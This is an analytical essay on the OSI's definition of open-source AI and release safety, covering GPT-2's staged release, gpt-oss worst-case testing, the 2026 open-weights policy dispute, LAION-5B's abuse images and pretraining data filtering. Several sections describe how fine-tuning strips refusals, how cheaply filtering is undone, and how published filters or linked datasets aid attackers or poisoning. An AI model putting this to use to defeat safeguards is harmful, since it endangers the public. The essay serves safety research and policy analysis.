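A developer that wants a release to meet the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open-source AI has to give up certain precautions, though hardly any developer seems to have changed a release to meet it. The OSI requires that people can use the system "without having to ask for permission" and share it for any purpose, which limits what a developer can demand of people who receive a model. The developer can still choose when to release the model, or keep it private.

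An earlier draft of the Open Source Initiative's definition, version 0.0.6, described open-source AI as a system "made available to the public". Version 1.0 leaves out "to the public", so a developer could apparently give an open-source model to ten hospitals and nobody else, as the GNU Project allows with free software. The final text is not entirely clear, because it also mentions assuring that the parameters are "freely available to all", which could mean either that everyone has legal permission to use them or that everyone can actually get them. Under either reading, any of the ten hospitals could publish its copy.

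### Which precautions the definition allows

| Precaution | Under the OSI's definition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Ignored | No rule covers whether developers test a model or what they do with the results |
| Withholding a dangerous model | Ignored | The definition covers only systems that developers release |
| Delaying the weights | Permitted | There is no deadline, though the model is not open source in the meantime |
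| Releasing smaller versions first | Permitted | Each version qualifies or fails separately |
| Early access for chosen partners on restrictive terms | Permitted before the open release | The partners' version is not open source while the restrictions last |
| Permanent gated access | Forbidden | Users would need permission, and recipients must be free to share the weights |

Of these approaches, only permanent gating is incompatible with the open-source label. Even if the OSI tolerated a registration form, it would do little to control access, because anyone who got through it could legally repost the weights for people who had not. The European Commission is more lenient about verifying users, but its guidelines cover only who qualifies for the legal exemption.

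How much unrestricted access reduces safety depends on how well access restrictions work. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many organisations receive the weights. Suppose each recipient has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them within a year. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. With 500, it is over 99 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but at any plausible rate, restricting access protects weights far better when they are shared with a few partners than with a whole research community. A developer can avoid most of this risk by letting partners use the model through an interface, without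 giving them the weights.

Some proposals would restrict access to only part of a model. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, suggests publishing the core weights but requiring identity checks for components that are especially useful for hacking, though he admits this is technically difficult. The published part could meet the OSI's definition if its data information and code were complete, but the restricted part could not.

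Özcan and colleagues propose a broader, tiered system in which a developer opens a model further as it demonstrates that the model is safe. A fully open model in the top tier could carry the OSI's "open source" label. A model that only vetted researchers could download would not qualify, and neither would one kept inside the company, so the label gives developers no reason to choose a middle tier.

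### GPT-2's four steps

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, it was cautious at first and open later. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published four sizes of the model over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

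OpenAI used the time between releases to look for misuse and help others prepare. In May it published text samples from all four sizes of the model so that researchers could train software to detect machine-written text. It also gave four outside institutions early access to the model so they could study subjects such as terrorist propaganda and people's susceptibility to disinformation. The institutions signed a non-commercial agreement, used the model through a secure interface, or did both. The OSI's definition would not allow a non-commercial agreement for an open-source model, but a developer could use one before the open release.

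The company monitored websites and forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no evidence in public forums that anyone was doing it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to have little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe. The results were a reason to worry less about amateurs, but they cannot show whether the delay prevented harm, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February.

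A staged release also delays access only until someone else publishes a similar model. While OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2, a student in Munich replicated it and decided not to publish the result, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could reproduce the model from what OpenAI had already described and released.

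When a developer chooses its own partners, as OpenAI did, an outside auditor who embarrasses the developer may fear losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. The OSI's definition would allow such a board, provided its role ended when the open release began.

### Worst-case tests for gpt-oss

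OpenAI next published the weights of a language model in August 2025, when it released both sizes of gpt-oss at once and relied on testing done beforehand. Determined users can remove the safeguards built into open weights, so testing only the released version may miss what the model could do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to account for this.

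OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could adapt gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch. They then trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared these with other models. OpenAI did not release the versions it trained for this test.

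OpenAI's threshold for concern, which it calls "High" capability, is also comparative. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could already get. OpenAI had judged that its hosted model o3 fell below this threshold. The adapted gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the adapted model did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek's R1 that could browse the web.

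*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the adapted model did not reach High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. These findings contributed to the company's decision to publish.

OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results itself, apart from SecureBio's contribution. The biology tests were mostly questions about knowledge and laboratory problems, which are only a proxy for what someone could do with real materials. Wallace and colleagues also did not adapt the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

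OpenAI cut the amount of biology in several of the training datasets by about half, another precaution that would remain in place after release. This seems to have made little difference. The company's o4-mini model, trained without this reduction, got similar scores on the biology tests.

OpenAI then released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, so using an OSI-approved licence did not stop it from testing carefully. The model fails the OSI's AI definition for reasons unrelated to these precautions. OpenAI also withheld the weights of more dangerous systems, including ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product it was already treating as High capability in biology.

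The choice was fairly easy because the adapted version of gpt-oss did not reach the threshold. If it had, OpenAI could have delayed the release, weakened the model or kept it on its own servers, all of which the definition permits.

### How much a model adds to existing danger

OpenAI compared its model with other open models to try to measure marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what would happen anyway. Suppose fraudsters using existing tools cheat 1,000 people a year, and a new open model would raise this to 1,030. The model's marginal harm is 30 victims a year, even if the fraudsters switch to it and use it against all 1,030.

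This is the right comparison for a single release, because withholding the model would protect only those 30 people. It can be misleading for a series of releases. If ten successive models each raise the number of victims by 3 per cent, the total rises from 1,000 to about 1,344, although every developer could say that its model made little difference.

A careless release also makes the next one look safer, because once one company has published a dangerous model, others can publish similar ones with little added risk. The most important release decision therefore falls to the first developer to reach a new level of capability, which may also have the least time to decide if the race is close.

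The risk a released model adds also depends on the baseline. Compared with a hosted chatbot, it may add little if criminals can easily get around the chatbot's safeguards, but much more if the hosting company catches and blocks most of them. Comparing test scores is not enough to tell which is true, because the scores don't measure how well the company monitors its service.

### The danger in late 2026

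Open models have come much closer to the best closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. In August 2026 the Open Source Initiative cited Mozilla's finding that the gap on certain tasks, including coding, had narrowed to 3 per cent by some measures. One figure is in months and the other is a percentage, so they don't show exactly how fast the gap closed.

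The best open models are now mostly Chinese. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes as the largest open-weight model in the world. K3 approached the performance of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Attackers may soon be able to use downloadable models for anything that closed models can help them do today.

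Outside evaluations of earlier Chinese models had already found knowledge relevant to misuse. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, tested DeepSeek's R1 on offensive hacking, and De Gregorio reports that the model got more than 90 per cent right on a multiple-choice test. Such a test measures what a model knows, but an attacker also needs the model to carry out a long series of steps without getting stuck. SecureBio's tests of R1 give a similar kind of evidence for biology. Both evaluations date from 2025 and cover a much weaker model than Kimi K3, so they are best read as a minimum for what open models could do by late 2026.

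Hacking provides more direct evidence of harm. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations defend against hackers, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer illicit access to hosted models.

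In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models still struggled to carry out complex cyberattacks from start to finish, but the NCSC's report suggests that this is out of date. Organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks by people using software that lets AI agents do much of the work.

The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave them no new capability. This is evidence against a large increase in what a typical attacker can do, but it does not mean the marginal risk is zero. An attacker who can try the same trick on a hundred companies with the effort once needed for one will probably find more victims. Some attackers, though, would have used stolen access to closed models, bought from the resellers, if no open models had existed. The NCSC's remarks do not separate these attackers from the others, so we cannot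 tell from them how much of the rise is due to open weights.

Only some of this evidence estimates marginal risk, and none of it does so completely:

| Evidence | What it measures | Does it estimate marginal risk? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, 2025 | Scores in biology and hacking, beside those of open and closed models | Partly: it compares abilities, not harm |
| MITRE's test of DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Knowledge of offensive hacking | No |
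| Mozilla's 3 per cent gap, 2026 | Performance on ordinary tasks | No |
| NCSC report, 2026 | Attacks reported by organisations | Partly: it says what was not new, but has no figure for attacks without open models |

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) says in *Openness Made All of This Possible*, published in July 2026, that research it had cited in comments on the White House's AI plan found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. That does not show that the two are equally vulnerable, and the comments predate Kimi K3 and the attacks that the NCSC described.

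### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 led American officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. According to the OSI, the measures reportedly under discussion include trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order. Officials also had a commercial complaint. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation.

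Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations signed it on the first day, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI had signed by the next day, and Google joined that weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called Anthropic the only frontier lab that had declined to sign.

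The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have, and that many outside researchers will find faults that a single company would miss. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

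OpenAI signed the letter, but two days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI told Axios that it supported openness within a national framework for evaluating new models quickly and managing their risks, but it had not explained how the framework would work. This position is compatible with the letter's opposition to early restrictions, provided the evaluations do not become restrictions themselves.

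Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about criminals. He wanted mandatory tests for dangerous abilities before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, was released, with less capable models exempt. He also disputed the letter's claim about defenders, arguing that in biology an attacker might be able to act quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

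The two sides disagree most about when there is enough evidence to act. The signatories want protections to follow demonstrated harm. This works well for a hosted service because the company can change it afterwards, but if the weights have been published, it may be too late to do anything about the model that caused the harm. Amodei's tests would come earlier, though they could block a useful model because of a danger that never occurs.

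Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among the critics who warned that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and many of the other signatories build products on those models. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they do not show which side is right about the risks from biology or hacking.

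The argument was about open weights, and the OSI's definition had little bearing on it. The letter opens with the history of open-source software, yet it includes no request to publish training data or code. Amodei's tests would not conflict with the definition, because once a model had passed them, its developer could release it with every freedom the OSI requires.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) opposed the proposed restrictions but accepted that more capable technology required a "more mindful approach" to development and release. It did not specify any precautions. In September 2026 it joined the Open Forum for AI, a university-led group, in calling for more open American models. The OSI's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) gives competition, local control and lower costs as the reasons. It sets no safety condition for these models, and the definition does not address the subject either.

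### Prestige or competition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) could make releases more hazardous if developers removed their gates to earn the open-source label. Some evidence suggests that developers value at least the appearance of openness. The OSI takes the popularity of approved licences among leading open models as a sign that their developers want to meet the community's expectations. The July letter also appeals to the reputation of open-source software to defend open models, although most of these models don't meet the OSI's AI definition.

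Developers that gave up gated access to earn the open-source label are harder to find. OpenAI ended GPT-2's staged release after finding little misuse and seeing other people replicate the model. A leak cut short Stability AI's staged release. Both companies had reason enough without the label, and both staged releases ended years before the OSI wrote its definition of open-source AI.

Competition explains the recent releases better. The ATOM Project, a campaign for stronger American open models, wrote in November 2025 that the United States and China each had about 20 labs releasing good open models. It thought the American models had much less impact because many were smaller and had more restrictive licences. This is a campaigner's judgement, and it does not separate the effect of the licences from that of size. But a company that accepted it would have a strong commercial reason to remove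 restrictions, whatever the OSI thought of them.

The same reasoning applies to making users apply and wait for access. If one company does this while a rival offers a similar model for immediate download, many users will choose the rival, and they would do so even without a definition of open source.

The prestige of the open-source label overlaps with competition for customers, because the OSI's list helped make customers' preferred licences familiar. A developer who adds an approval form also loses, in the community's eyes, the right to call its model open source, a term customers like. The label probably makes gated access somewhat less attractive. It is impossible to say by how much without evidence of a developer that wavered between gated and open release, but competition looks like the larger influence.

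The definition could also lead a worried developer to make a safer choice. If a company cannot vet who receives a model's weights and still call the model open source, it might decide to keep a dangerous model on its own servers. That would be safer than giving the weights to hundreds of approved applicants, any of whom might leak them. But the definition gives a company determined to publish the weights a reason to release them without vetting.

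If competition is the main cause, changing the definition to allow gated access would do little to slow unrestricted releases, because a company could still win users by offering its weights without restrictions. Mandatory testing would reduce that advantage because it would apply to every developer of a sufficiently capable model, whatever the developer called its release. Amodei acknowledges that the testing requirement would have to include China, where many of the strongest open models come from.

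## Does publishing data and training code make a release safer or more dangerous?

Tests can show what a model is able to do, but outsiders need its training code and data to see how the developer made it. They can use these to look for poisoned, illegal or biased examples, trace a model's behaviour to its cause and check the developer's claims about safety. But published data can spread harmful material, and a published filter can show people what the developer removed. Both make it cheaper to build a similar model.

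### Illegal images in an open dataset

The LAION-5B dataset had both good and bad effects. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2022 as a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with accompanying text. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION ran its own filters for illegal content before the release.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that the dataset included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse that the filters had missed. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases kept by child-protection organisations, so they never had to view the abuse. They reported their matches to the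 American organisation that handles such cases, and its Canadian counterpart confirmed them where possible. This check requires the list of images, so nobody could have run it on Stable Diffusion's weights alone.

The same list had been giving everyone who downloaded it links to the abuse. LAION took the dataset down as soon as it learned of the report, but could not retrieve other people's copies. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Thiel thought a scrape of the whole internet belonged in a research operation, if anywhere, and told reporters that nobody should have open-sourced it without "a lot more rigorous attention". Fortune (2023) reports that the Stanford group wanted people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

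A secret dataset might well have contained the same images, though it would not have distributed the links. The images came from many sources, including mainstream social media, so any company that scraped the web as widely could have collected them. A careful company would have checked its data against the same databases. But nobody outside would have known if a company skipped this check, and it could have kept training models on the images.

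The cleaned version shows that a developer can keep most of the benefit of publishing data with less of the harm. LAION (2024) compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection groups and removed 2,236 links, over half of which were probably already dead. It released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, only to people who stated their affiliation and agreed to use it for research. Anyone with an old copy can find what to delete by comparing it with the new one. LAION considers this safe because it also removed tens of millions of other links, so the comparison does not single out the illegal ones.

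### Tracing what a model learned

In the experiments on what Olmo memorises and forgets, researchers with the full dataset could confirm that the model had not already been trained on the inserted information. The checkpoints then let them see when the model learned it and how quickly the model forgot it. Someone with only the final weights can test whether a model can reproduce a fact, but not how often that fact appeared in the training data.

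How well a model remembers something it has read only once matters for safety because it affects how thorough a data filter has to be. A filter can miss a few dangerous documents without much consequence if the model soon forgets them, but not if one reading is enough for the model to retain them. The Open Source Initiative uses the Olmo research to argue that outsiders need more than weights to decide whether they can trust a model's output, though the experiment it describes was about memory in general and did not uncover a danger.

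Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) go further in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, arguing that outside researchers cannot verify safety claims at all without the training data and details of later training. One of them works at LAION, so the group has some stake in open data. Their argument holds for some safety claims but not all. Testers can measure hacking ability, for example, by giving a model tasks, without seeing its training data. British and American government institutes did this with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly less capable at hacking than the most recent leading models.

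Claims about how a developer made a model safer are harder to check without the training data. In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking-related data from the training data for its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. It still did better than its predecessor. Outsiders with the weights could run their own hacking tests, but they would need the data or the unfiltered version to learn what Moonshot had removed and whether the removal explained the lower score.

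### Removing knowledge before training

Data filtering, Moonshot's approach, has become one of the main hopes for making open weights safer. It tries to keep a model from learning the answers to dangerous questions, rather than training it to refuse them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. In one version they discarded any document with at least two such terms, about 8 per cent of the main dataset. In another, for the last stage of training, they kept those flagged documents that a small AI classifier labelled harmless. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing used in training.

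The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biology that served as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They scored no better than chance when they could not compare a list of possible answers. Their general knowledge was not noticeably worse. The researchers then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after the initial training.

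The filtered models could still use the missing information well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. An extra safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text helped, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for tendencies such as writing abusive text. The models were small and the tests were multiple-choice, so the results are weak evidence of whether a stronger model could work out the missing facts for itself.

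Later research has improved the method but also made its weakness clearer:

| Study | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, January 2026 | Filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents | Removed the target knowledge at less cost to the rest, and worked better in larger models |
| Maiwald and colleagues, October 2026 | Removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models | Weakened the models on viral proteins, but fine-tuning restored the ability for under $80 |
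| Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026 | Filtered medical text and also trained the model against learning it | Relearning took over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as after filtering alone |

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is still imprecise, because it removes text about a subject and not just the text that teaches a dangerous skill. Glarou and Jaggi got the most durable result in *DETER* (2026), but with a model of only a billion parameters.

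Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, give the most worrying figure. Their $80 is the cost of computing for their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, and assumes that the attacker already has the missing data. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. They also estimate that someone could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. That estimate may be too low, since O'Brien's team reported that their models still scored well below the unfiltered one after a run of that length. Either way, the cost of computing would not stop a determined group.

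O'Brien (2026), the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, wrote on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2026 that filtering alone is not enough for open weights, and worried that the paper had given "a too rosy picture". In 2025 he had thought that an attacker who could already search for information would gain little by feeding it to a model. He changed his mind after finding that AI agents greatly sped up his programming, even though he already had the skill.

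If computing costs so little, the attacker's main difficulty may be finding good data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology test they used and its accompanying documents came from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that actually dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. A developer who filters out such material has already done some of that work, so the risk depends partly on how much of the filter the developer has to publish.

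### Disclosing a filter without writing a guide

The Open Source Initiative's definition requires the published code to be "the full specification of how the data was processed and filtered". Suppose a developer starts with a public collection of web pages, removes those about dangerous biology and trains a model on the rest. The developer need not list or describe the removed pages, because the data rules cover only training data. But it must say where it got the public data and publish the working filter. Someone with the same collection could then run the filter and keep the pages it rejects.

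The definition's allowance for unshareable data doesn't solve this, because it covers training data but not code, and the filter counts as code. The definition also leaves unclear whether "full specification" includes a list of search terms or a trained classifier. Read literally, it probably does, since nobody could repeat the filtering without them.

How much the rejected pages would help an attacker depends on the filter's precision. The simple word search in *Deep Ignorance* flagged a lot of harmless text, and in the last stage of training the classifier cleared nearly half of what it had flagged. The pages flagged by the word search would not be much of a guide to weapons, because so many of them contain ordinary biology. A filter that marks individual dangerous passages, as Rathi and Radford's method might, would do less damage to the model, but the marked passages would be much more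 useful to an attacker.

O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models but withheld the text they had removed. That was a sensible compromise for a stand-in subject, though it would protect less if the source collection were public and the subject truly dangerous. A developer in that position has a few ways to meet the definition:

- It can use a broad filter and accept that the model will lose some harmless knowledge.
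- It can build the dataset from sources that never contained the dangerous material, leaving little to filter.
- It can remove a large amount of unrelated material at the same time, as LAION did. This works less well for text, because people can search the removed documents by subject.

A developer can therefore comply without publishing a guide, but only by giving up the most precise filters or choosing its sources carefully. If a company kept a precise filter secret but let a trusted auditor inspect it, its release would probably not meet the definition. The company would lose little more than the open-source label, so the rule is unlikely to force a dangerous disclosure. But it would still deny the company the label for taking a reasonable precaution. The OSI could fix this by accepting a description of a filter's sensitive parts, as it does for data that can't be shared.

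### Controlling the data at its source

Filtering by one developer doesn't restrict access to the same data elsewhere. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes controlling the most dangerous biological data before AI developers can get it. It sorts data into five levels according to what a model could learn from it. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of biological data, has no restrictions. Higher levels add access logs, identity checks and approval of each use, and the top level covers data on changes that could make a pandemic virus more dangerous.

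Researchers would run their code on data from the two highest levels inside a secure computing system, and only results that passed a safety check could leave. An independent board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. The controls would lapse for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

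Two narrower kinds of control already exist, at least in experiments:

| What is controlled | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New pathogen data | Five levels of access, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose | Older data stays public, and other countries would need similar rules |
| A single dataset | People register before downloading it, as with the documents behind the biology test in *Deep Ignorance* | Anyone approved can pass on a copy |
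| Part of a model | Training confines the dangerous knowledge to a few parameters, which the developer deletes from the public version | The complete version could leak |

Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal deals most directly with the attacker's need for data. They argue that it could make open models easier to release, because fine-tuning would be less of a concern if the data for it were hard to get. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this. Their models needed examples from a particular family of viruses to become good at predicting its proteins. The two papers share two authors, so this support is not fully independent. The proposal also covers only new data, and most of the relevant protein data is already public.

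The proposal mostly fits the OSI's definition, because a developer who trains on controlled data can describe that data as unshareable and still release an open-source model. The two conflict at the highest levels, where researchers should not be able to take the weights of a model trained on very hazardous data out of the secure system. Such a model could be neither open source nor open-weight, so this restriction does not penalise disclosure.

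### The same model released in two ways

Suppose a developer has finished a language model and must decide whether to publish only its weights or the data and training code as well. The model's abilities are the same either way, and so is the developer's inability to recall it. The main features that make a release more or less hazardous change as follows:

| Feature | Weights only | Weights, data and training code |
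|---|---|---|
| Capability | Anyone can run and adapt the model | The same, and others can build successors more cheaply |
| Testing before release | Outsiders can repeat the developer's tests | They can also check whether the test questions were in the training data |
| Safeguards | Fine-tuning removes refusals, while filtering lasts somewhat longer | The same, but the published filter may help people find the missing data |
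| Control over access | Nobody can limit who gets the weights | Harmful or private material in the data spreads too |
| Outside scrutiny | Researchers can study the model's behaviour and internals | They can also trace a fault to its source |

For most kinds of misuse, the training data and code are useful only to auditors. A fraudster can already use the weights to write persuasive letters, and a hacker can use them to find weaknesses in software if the model is good enough. Neither needs the original data to remove the model's refusals, and knowing which web pages the model learned to write from would not help them.

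Training data is useful to an attacker when the model lacks something the attacker wants. If the developer filtered out dangerous biology, the weights alone will be of little help, but a working filter or a copy of the removed text could save the attacker time and money in adding it back. This risk is greatest with specialised biological models, which are small enough to retrain cheaply. The developer can avoid much of it by withholding the hazardous data and publishing the rest.

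Data can also be dangerous without any model, as the links in LAION-5B were. A published list of sources can help someone poison the next model that uses it. LAION distributed links rather than images, so anyone who controlled a linked page could later replace the picture. After researchers described such attacks, LAION recorded fingerprints of the original images in early 2023 to guard against them. Those fingerprints later helped it find the illegal images.

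Training code mainly helps people who want to build a new model. Tan and colleagues note that training a modern large model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so few criminals could use the code at that scale. A rival company or a government could, though many of them already have good code. Publishing data or code has a larger effect when one group pays for the computing and many others use the resulting model. Open data from LAION helped developers create Stable Diffusion. The Stanford Internet Observatory had earlier found that open image generators made it possible to produce realistic imagery that facilitates child sexual exploitation. Most people who misuse those generators don't need the dataset themselves, but its publication made the generators easier to build.

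A full release is therefore safer than a weights-only release of the same model if the developer checks the data for illegal and hazardous material before publishing it, and if someone then inspects it. Publishing unchecked data spreads any such material it contains, and if nobody inspects the data, the public bears the risks of disclosure with little of the safety benefit.

### How often anyone looks

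Nobody seems to have counted how often outsiders audit published training data. LAION-5B was one of the best-known datasets, yet the Stanford report came more than a year after its release. Smaller datasets presumably get less attention. The case also became famous because the audit found something, so it can't be used to estimate how many datasets have never been examined.

Audits may be rare because they are difficult. Tan and colleagues note that volunteers struggle even to download and store a large dataset. The Stanford researchers also needed fingerprint databases that child-protection groups do not share with everyone. No comparable database exists for poisoned text or dangerous biology, so an auditor would have to decide what to look for.

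A useful study would sample published datasets and record whether any outsider had searched each one for illegal, poisoned or hazardous material, how long after release they did so, and what they found. It should also track what happened after any problems were found. LAION urged everyone to replace the old dataset with the cleaned one, but it cannot know how many copies of the original are still in use.
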